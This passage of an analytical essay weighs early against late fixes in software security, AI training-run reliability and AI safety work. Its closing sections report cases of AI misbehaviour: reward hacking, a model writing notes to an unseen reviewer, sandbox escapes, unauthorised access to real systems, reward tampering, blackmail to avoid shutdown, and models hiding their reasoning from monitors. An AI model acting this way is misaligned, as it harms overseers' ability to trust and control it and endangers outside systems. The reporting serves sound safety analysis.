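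The study also includes only vulnerabilities that someone found, and undiscovered ones could be far older. Alexopoulos and colleagues saw no evidence that developers were introducing fewer vulnerabilities over time, although parts of the code in some projects seemed to mature.

AI tools are now testing the assumption that old code is safe. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) quotes an account in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found severe vulnerabilities in heavily tested code, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades. If such finds are common, old code contains more vulnerabilities than the decay curve suggests. AI-assisted discovery will also make counts from 2026 hard to compare with earlier ones. Microsoft fixed a record 622 vulnerabilities in July and credited AI with much of the surge, The Next Web reports.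 Android's November update fixed more than 200 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), but that total doesn't show how many involved memory safety. Google does not appear to have published newer figures for Rust's review times and rollbacks.

Google already makes exceptions for old code that attackers can easily reach. Chromium's developers switched to Rust versions of the components that read images, fonts and other data from the web. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) describes how Google added a Rust component to the Pixel 10 phone's existing modem software instead of rewriting it.

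AI could also reduce the work of a full rewrite. *Req2Rust* (2026) presents a system that converts whole C++ projects to Rust by first writing down what the original code must do. Its conversions passed 91.9 per cent of tests, compared with 69.5 per cent for direct conversion with Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers would still have to fix the remaining failures and look for mistakes that the tests missed. For stable code with few vulnerabilities left, that work could easily take longer than the repairs the rewrite would prevent.

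## Faults and data errors in AI training runs

When a change to Android fails, Google's engineers can withdraw it while everyone else keeps working, but a failure in a large AI training run usually stops the whole run. Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the text in an enormous collection. Pretraining can take months on thousands of GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In each step, every GPU does its share of the calculation and exchanges results with the others, and none can begin the next step until all have finished.

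One broken GPU can halt a training run that uses 16,000. Engineers replace the faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and the GPUs redo all the work done since that checkpoint. If pretraining is on the project's critical path, each hour lost to a failure delays the model by an hour. In that case, reliability work can bring the release date forward whatever the cost-escalation ratio is.

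### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint takes time too. Suppose each save takes time d, the team saves once every t, and failures come on average once every M. Saving uses up a share d/t of the time. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so it destroys t/2 of work on average, which adds t/(2M):

lost share ≈ d/t + t/(2M)

Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is least when the two are equal, which gives

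t = √(2dM), with a lost share of √(2d/M)

The rule dates from 1974. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation. The table applies the rule to a run that fails every three hours.

| Time to save | Best interval | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10.5% |
| 5 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 3.0% |

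If the run needs 50 days of useful computing, it takes about 56 days when each save takes one minute and 51.5 days when each takes five seconds. Faster saving therefore finishes the run roughly four days sooner. The lost time grows with the square root of the save time, so engineers have to cut the save time to a quarter to halve the loss.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* notes that the approximation stops being accurate when failures come more often than checkpoints. The formula also leaves out restart time. If a restart takes time R and the average time between failures is M, restarts add about R/M to the share of time lost. With a failure every three hours, a ten-minute restart adds 5.6 per cent, which is more than the whole loss from five-second saves.

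Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies the formula to the 504-GPU cluster that trained the language model Solar Open. Runs ended abnormally once every 56 hours on average, and a save took about 18 seconds. The team saved every 133.5 minutes in the main phase, although the best interval was about 45 minutes. By the formula, it lost 2.2 per cent of its time, compared with 1.3 per cent at the best interval. The team could have saved more often just by changing a setting.

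Recovery probably took more time. Loading the checkpoint and data took 33 minutes on average, and the median downtime was 1.9 hours when software retried automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted the run by hand. At one failure every 56 hours, those downtimes would take up about 3.4 and 5.9 per cent of the time. But the comparison includes only 12 series of automatic retries, of which four succeeded. Failures were also not randomly assigned to the two methods, so people may have dealt with harder ones.

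### Published runs at Meta and ByteDance

Four papers from Meta and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, cover much larger clusters. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a Meta model with 175 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training a later Meta model. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a three-month run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, has the newest figures.

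| Run | GPUs | Average time between failures | Useful share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2021–22 | 992 | 14 hours or less | 52–59% (outside estimate) |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | 14 hours or less | Up to 97% |
| Meta, 2026 | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, 2026, everything restarts | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% (calculated) |
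| Meta, 2026, only one group restarts | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% (calculated) |

Engineers restarted OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that software restarted it more than 70 times. The figure for the useful share of training time comes from *opt 175b*, notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, which divide the time the calculation should have taken by the time it took. This method counts slow stretches as lost time and assumes a speed that Zhang and colleagues give as the highest they reached, so the real share was probably higher. However, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) puts the waste at 56 per cent, so OPT's figure is only a rough starting point.

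Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, of which 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work. Epoch AI estimates that saving a checkpoint every four minutes, at 2.5 seconds per save, would have limited lost training time to about 2.1 per cent. Adding the five minutes that Epoch AI allows for loading a checkpoint brings the total to nearly 5 per cent. Both figures are consistent with Meta's report of over 90 per cent effective training time.

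The rise from OPT to the later runs is impressive, since Llama 3 used 16 times as many GPUs. But Meta had newer chips and more experience by then, and none of these teams trained the same model both with and without the reliability work. According to *FailBench* (2026), no published study had compared the recovery methods on one cluster with the same failures.

### Comparing the parts of a recovery system

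ByteDance compared parts of its system with alternatives. On 16,384 GPUs, its system took 65 seconds to restart training after a code change, compared with 768 seconds when engineers put the whole job back in the queue. Saving a checkpoint paused training for about 0.02 seconds with ByteDance's system, compared with 13 seconds with a standard tool.

When Wan and colleagues saved at every training step, training ran at 43 per cent of full speed with the standard tool and 99 per cent with ByteDance's method. That 56-point difference overstates the gain, because nobody would save at every step if each save took 13 seconds. With a failure every three hours, a team using the standard tool would save about every nine minutes and lose 4.9 per cent of its training time. With ByteDance's method the loss is just under 1 per cent, so the gain is about four percentage points.

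Quick restarts also made it easier to change the code during a run. ByteDance's engineers kept improving it, and by the end one model was training 1.25 times as fast as at the start and another 1.58 times. Those gains are much larger than the difference between 90 and 97 per cent useful time. Some changes introduced defects, and rollbacks resolved roughly 7 to 11 per cent of the incidents in the two runs. In this case the reliability work helped partly by making late changes easier, so the team had less need to get everything right before it started.

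### Training on 100,000 GPUs

Larger clusters fail more often and can also take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The whole recovery took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute recovery leaves eight minutes for training, or 44 per cent of the time.

Their remedy is to divide the cluster into groups, each with a full copy of the model and different training data. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue after a pause of about three minutes. This raises useful time to 80 per cent, so a model that needs 30 days of computing would take about 38 days instead of 68.

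Salpekar and colleagues measured the pauses on 98,000 GPUs, but the shares of useful time depend heavily on the figure of 18 minutes between failures. Their cluster of 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, 98,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 51 minutes if each server holds eight GPUs. Restarting everything would then leave about 80 per cent useful time, and the new method would raise it to 94 per cent. The larger cluster spans several buildings and may well fail more often per server, so the gain could be anywhere between 14 and 36 percentage points. They tested the method's effect on the model's accuracy with only 256 GPUs and found no significant loss.

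Epoch AI's title is hard to reconcile with the 44 per cent figure. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that spare machines are ready and counts mainly the time spent saving progress and the work lost, but at Meta restarting took up most of the lost time.

### What the engineering costs

None of these papers reports how many hours engineers spent. Salpekar and colleagues mention "a significant amount of engineering effort" on restart times alone. Wan and colleagues report about 40,000 lines of code in their software and four spare machines for a job on 1,024.

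If reliability work saved one percentage point of a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, it would free about 207,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, those are worth roughly $415,000, which could employ one or two engineers for a year. ByteDance ran more than 778,000 training jobs of all sizes in three months, so it can also reuse its system on other jobs. On Lablup's 504 GPUs, one percentage point over 55 days is worth about $13,000 at the same price. A team that size should probably adopt existing recovery software instead of writing its own.

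### Faulty chips that give no warning

Unlike a crash, some faults let a training run continue, so engineers may not notice them at once. For example, a defective chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini training. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven machines, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

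Each training step starts from the parameters that the last one produced, so later steps build on any corruption. If the team has to go back to a clean checkpoint, it repeats all the training since the fault. If a harmful fault occurs every ten days and engineers take a day to notice it, they lose about 10 per cent of the run. If software detects it within one step, which takes about 20 seconds on Meta's cluster, they lose almost nothing. The late fix means repeating over 4,000 times as much computing as the early one. The delayed issue effect was hard to find in the 171 software projects, but here it follows from how training works.

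But many of these faults do no lasting harm. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), researchers trained models on machines known to be faulty. Most of the models they fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) performed about as well as those from a healthy machine, but in some cases the errors completely ruined the parameters. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd and Wiesner found that repeating the latest step as soon as software detects a suspicious change largely prevents the damage. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than OPT-175B, so the method still needs testing at full scale.

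Slow detection also makes checkpoints less useful, because a recent one may already contain the error. A team that saves every few minutes but takes a day to notice corruption has to keep at least one checkpoint that is more than a day old.

### Errors in data and in the code that handles it

Wrong labels and faulty data can stay hidden even longer, sometimes until people use the finished model. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) used the term "data cascade" for what happens when a data problem causes further problems that grow over time. They interviewed 53 practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked on AI for fields such as health and conservation. They found that 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45 per cent two or more in a single project. The interviews suggest that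 such problems are common where data is hard to collect, but they don't show how much time the projects lost or how much earlier checks would have saved.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that Amazon runs before its teams train newly released models on their own data. Each check compares one part of the process with a trusted reference. For example, one compares the text that reaches the model with the official conversation format. In September and October 2026, the checks found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, and 32 of them caused no visible failure.

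Engineers usually watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text and should fall as training goes on. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems occurred in runs that had passed tests for stable training. In one case, the software left out the marker that ends a reply, so the model never learned when to stop. In another, the software loaded part of a model with rows and columns swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell, and the run passed the stability tests.

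Recovery software can have silent defects too. When one model resumed from a checkpoint, the software had lost its count of training steps. The loss then differed by up to 3.7 per cent from an uninterrupted run, compared with at most 0.02 per cent between repeated uninterrupted runs. A team that restarts every three hours therefore has good reason to test its restarts before a long run.

Such tests can require little time or hardware. Amazon's data check runs without GPUs and found most of the formatting problems before training began. A test on one server took about three minutes to reproduce another fault, which had crashed a run on eight servers. But Wen and colleagues don't compare the total resources the checks used with the training they saved. They also chose new models, in which faults are presumably more common than in established ones.

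They also cite a 2020 study of 400 failed jobs at Microsoft. Failures during model evaluation made up 24 per cent of the total but used 81 per cent of the GPU time. On average, evaluation failures used more than 13 times as much GPU time as other failures did. That time includes all the computing done before the failure, and some of it may not have been wasted. For instance, if the evaluation program crashed after the team had saved the model, the team could run the evaluation again without retraining the model.

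### When to retrain and when to patch

The example with silent corruption assumed that the team has to repeat the work. Often it has a cheaper choice, so the cost of a late fix is

late cost = the smaller of (training since the error) and (cost of a patch that works)

Suppose a data error enters on day 10 of a 50-day run. Restarting from day 10 means repeating two days of training if the team notices the error on day 12, and 40 days if it notices at the end. But three days of further training on corrected data might be enough instead, in which case the error would delay the run by at most three days, however late the team found it.

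Developers have used patches like this for years. When the loss of OPT-175B rose sharply, Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint and made smaller adjustments at each step. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes returning to the checkpoint before a sudden rise in loss and skipping a billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. During Llama 3's training, Meta found that some of its data was poor and used less of it from then on. Meta didn't restart the training, although using less of the poor data could not have removed what the model had already learned from it.

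Duplicated text is harder to deal with after training. Zhang and colleagues found many duplicates in the Pile, a public text collection, and advised others to remove them before training. If a tenth of the data is unwanted copies, a tenth of the computing time goes to text the model has already seen, and a later fix cannot recover that time.

Whether a patch works depends on what the error changed. If the software damages a model only when exporting it, engineers can correct the export program and run it again. A model that hasn't learned to end its replies may need only a short extra round of training on correctly formatted examples. Developers often hope that this approach will also remove harmful behaviour. In one of Amazon's tests, though, rounding left 92 per cent of the sampled parameters unchanged when a training step should have adjusted them. The model had missed most of the intended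 learning, so the team would have to repeat that training.

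## Early and late safety work on AI models

A model may cheat to complete a task or help people write malware even if its training run finished without any hardware or data fault. Developers regard such behaviour as a defect, but they can't repair it the way a programmer fixes a crash by changing the faulty line of code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters acting together, and nobody can identify a single one that is wrong. Developers have to change what the model learns from, train it further, or control how people can use it.

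Further training may change a model's behaviour only in situations like those in the new examples. Developers also often discover a defect only when they test a trained model, so in early safety work they have to guess what will go wrong. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model tended to earn rewards in training without doing the assigned task, which engineers call reward hacking. The company did not detect this until late in the training run.

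### Where developers can act

Developers can remove text from the pretraining data so that the model never learns from it, or change the model's behaviour in post-training. They can also add filters to the finished model that block dangerous requests and replies, and monitors that stop suspicious actions. If these measures aren't good enough, they can delay the release.

The table draws on three sources. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost and durability of data filtering. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies post-training at Anthropic. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates the cost of monitoring models during training and testing.

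| Remedy | Cost | Time | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Under 1% of training compute | 1.5 days on 80 GPUs, before training | Survives long attempts to retrain the model |
| Post-training | As little as 3 million tokens of examples | Much shorter than pretraining | Further training can undo it, sometimes by accident |
| Filters and monitors | About 20% on top of the computing they monitor | As long as the model is in use | Only while the developer controls access |
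| Delaying release | Lost sales, and staff moved from other work | Weeks or months | Until release, unless the developer uses the time to improve the model or its filters |

A firm can also release a restricted version. Anthropic did so in June 2026 with Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used to filter training text took about 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. A developer who forgot to filter and had to pretrain again would therefore use about 120 times as much computing on the second training run as on the filter. This is close to Boehm's hundredfold ratio, but it applies only if no remedy that needs less computing works. The ratio is higher for larger models, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount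 of text, while the computing needed for training also grows with the size of the model.

Whether an easier fix, such as a filter or a rollback, works depends partly on who holds the model. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, anyone can run the model without the filters and retrain it. The developer also cannot recall the copies, so it cannot roll them back. Early safety work is therefore worth more for these "open-weight" models than for models that people can use only through the developer's servers.

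Filters also create ongoing problems for users. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the checks on its Astra model may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to security. These false alarms resemble those of code scanners, but they interrupt customers instead of the firm's own programmers.

### Experiments with early and late remedies

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early case for doing safety work during pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. A model normally learns to imitate all its training text, good and bad. In their best method, a second model scored the text for how well it matched human preferences, and the language model learned to predict text given its score. A user could then ask for high-scoring text.

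This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, and the models did about as well on other tasks. It also matched people's preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by training on feedback. Korbak's later *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that scoring the text takes little compute compared with pretraining. But the models were tiny by current standards.

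O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering a model's pretraining data still works as a safeguard when someone later tries to undo its effect. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using unfiltered data for one of them. For the others, they removed text about areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The strictest version of the filter removed all of these, while another used a classifier to readmit harmless documents in the last phase of training.

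The researchers compared the filtered models with models that had learned from all the text and then gone through "circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic. Before any attack, the two approaches worked about equally well. They then retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times as many as existing post-training methods had withstood. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles made circuit breaking ineffective but did not restore the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models.

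Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. A post-training safeguard that someone can remove for that price offers little protection in an open-weight model. The filtering cost more, about 2,900 GPU-hours or $5,800, but the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when given a passage containing the answer, much as the unfiltered one could. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the early and late defences complement each other. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied passages. The tests measured knowledge of facts used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, not whether anyone could build a weapon with the model's help.

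### Earlier is not always better

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data sources and treatments (such as rewriting harmful text) the same, but started the treatments after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. The models with a later start trained only on safe text until the treatments began.

Starting safety work 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training often gave the most robust models when the researchers generated text in the usual way. The advantage was clearest after further training on harmless data. Starting at the beginning worked better when the researchers also steered the model towards safe replies as it wrote. Developers therefore need to know how people will use a model before choosing when to start. None of the models with a later start had harmful text in their early data, so the result does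 not support leaving it in.

Work by Kutasov and colleagues is evidence that a late fix can be effective and require few resources. Tests during the training of Claude 4 had shown that the model sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Anthropic tried several kinds of post-training to stop this.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* summarises the company's figures. Training on examples of good replies reduced blackmail on one test from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding ethical reasoning to the same replies reduced it to 3 per cent. In another comparison, 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. The smaller set is about 0.0005 per cent of the text in each of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs, although good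 examples take more work to produce than ordinary web text.

The kind of training example also affected how widely the fix worked. Training directly on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits. A code patch can have the same weakness if a programmer handles only the input in the bug report, but the programmer can read the code to see what the patch covers. Anthropic could learn what its training had fixed only by testing the model in other situations.

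Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that in one evaluation Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of cases, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had done so. The company removed this behaviour from the test results without having to prevent it in pretraining. The later models' perfect score does not show how they behave outside that evaluation.

Safety work can also take place between pretraining and post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models at this stage on synthetic documents about the principles they should follow. Models given identical post-training could then adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents had described. Earlier work can thus change how well a later remedy generalises, an effect that a simple comparison of early and late repairs would miss.

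The results of the two main studies may differ because the studies tried to change different things. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their model to lack certain knowledge, and post-training tends to hide knowledge without erasing it. Kutasov and colleagues wanted their model to act differently with the knowledge it had. But the studies also tested their remedies differently, and the blackmail tests did not include a determined attempt to retrain the model. Neither study measured how long a developer would take to prepare a model for release.

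### Problems found during training

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Engineers call the tasks and their scoring software "environments". If the scoring has a flaw, training can reward cheating.

In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its replies even when nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive caveats because they earned a reward meant for honesty. Engineers went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and repeated three days of training. If they had noticed a month later, the same remedy would have meant repeating a month of training, much as with a hardware fault that goes undetected.

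By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its reviewers could check them, much as developers with AI tools can produce code faster than colleagues can review it. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and put them back only after repairs. A freeze on changes does not necessarily stop training, so its length does not measure delay.

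Anthropic also intended the freeze to deal with a mistake it had already found. Some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it may teach a model to conceal its actual reasoning. Monitors read the written reasoning to detect misconduct, so preventing the mistake early could help this much later check catch more of it.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see their effects. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, an isolated computer environment for testing, and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward. The company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misconduct, but it concentrated the flaws far more than a normal training run would. It doesn't show how much misconduct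 the April freeze prevented, or whether the freeze saved time.

The freeze did not prevent every problem. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported another case involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks to add monitoring. In a later assessment, it admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Spending more time on the same audits might not have helped, because the company had to add tests for behaviour it had not been looking for.

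### Delays at OpenAI

OpenAI reported spending six months on making GPT-4 safer before launching it in March 2023. *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, from the newsletter mtslive, puts the delay at seven months, which matches the time between the end of training in August 2022 and the launch. Some of the safety work had to wait for the finished model because testers needed it to probe its behaviour. OpenAI could perhaps have prepared tests and training examples earlier, but it also had to build a product around the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much sooner it could have launched.

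The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Unless the newer tests find such problems much faster, a few days of testing would miss them. Shorter testing can bring a release forward even if no early safety work has succeeded.

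In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. An unreleased model had broken out of a sandbox during a hacking test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

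Applying existing safeguards earlier would probably have prevented the break-in. Yang reports in *OpenAI Continues to Pause Frontier Model Training* (in Chinese) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company already had suitable monitoring but had not used it in this test because it underestimated the model. OpenAI later concluded from its own retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

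Astra's hacking ability was a separate reason for the pause and would have required stronger safeguards even without the break-in. OpenAI could have built some of these safeguards in advance, but that might have taken resources from other research. OpenAI responded to the break-in and the hacking ability during the same two weeks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay each caused.

OpenAI's estimate of the extra computing needed for monitoring allows a rough calculation. If a 50-day training run uses half its computing on model activity that needs monitoring, an extra 20 per cent on that half lengthens the run by a tenth, or five days, assuming the company adds no hardware. A pause like the one in August lasts 14 days, so monitoring from the start saves time if it prevents such a pause in more than about one run in three (5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36). OpenAI also needed the pause to strengthen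 its sandboxes and networks, so monitoring alone might not have prevented all of it.

The effect on release dates is uncertain. *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026, in Chinese) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the pause to affect later releases but not the next one. Two weeks later, OpenAI acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Liu also quotes online commenters who wondered whether companies might blame safety for training runs that had gone badly. They had no evidence of this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell such an excuse from a real safety delay.

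It is unclear how much early work contributed to Astra's later results. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task, Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI credits a combination of measures, from changes in pretraining to more careful grading in reinforcement learning, but has not published a comparison that separates their effects.

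### Delays at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

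If Anthropic had met its new standard by November, it would not have had this reason to wait. But it had already done a good deal of security work. In April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It then raised the standard as its models became more capable. A team that meets a standard early can still be delayed if the standard later rises.

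Anthropic had another reason to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. If slower progress was part of the goal, a company that finished its security work sooner might still have waited.

A six-week delay at the start could postpone the release by more or less than six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued, and a better method found during the wait could shorten the pretraining run. But Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and related work to alignment projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), which could slow the model further. Microsoft similarly took developers off Longhorn to improve the security of Windows XP, although its 2002 halt came when Windows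 Server 2003 was nearly finished, while Anthropic stopped before the expensive stage began.

Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Earlier work on the filters could plausibly have shortened this delay, because engineers can develop them on older models while training a new one. They still have to test the filters against what the new model can do, so even a well-prepared team may need some time before release.

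It is harder to judge the models described in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources also described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, which would make late monitoring less reliable.

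If researchers don't yet know a remedy, a product team cannot avoid the delay by starting the usual checks earlier. More research in previous years might have produced one, but nobody can know. Anthropic replied to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Holding back the release also does not remove the risks to the company's own systems, as the break-in at Hugging Face illustrated.

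### A tax on speed or a way past the gate

Many supporters of safety work accept that it slows development but consider it worthwhile. Anthropic describes pacing within a company as choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. OpenAI writes that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays". Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead to act on its mission.

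Altman also expects confidence in safety "to increasingly set the pace" of AI development, as quoted by SmarterX. If he is right, safety work is on the critical path, and finishing it a week earlier could bring a release forward by a week. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract staff and sometimes customers, and that rivals then adopt them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". This could make safety work profitable, but it does not show that any model ships sooner.

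Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disputes how much that race achieves. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's "top" is still far from adequate, and that the company encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that he welcomed the pauses but that companies must use the time to build serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. A pause without such work loses time and may leave the next model with the same problem.

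Both companies largely set their own release gates, so they can loosen them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that in August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic was still insisting that its safeguards were strong enough to continue. Differences like this could put the companies on different release schedules, and pressure from a faster rival gives a company a reason to relax its own rules.

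Early work saves less time if managers are likely to waive the delays it would prevent. In the monitoring example, five days of extra computing saved time overall if it prevented a two-week pause in more than about one run in three. If managers would enforce the pause only half the time, monitoring would have to prevent an incident in about seven runs in ten to save time. The harm from an incident might still justify monitoring that prevented incidents much less often.
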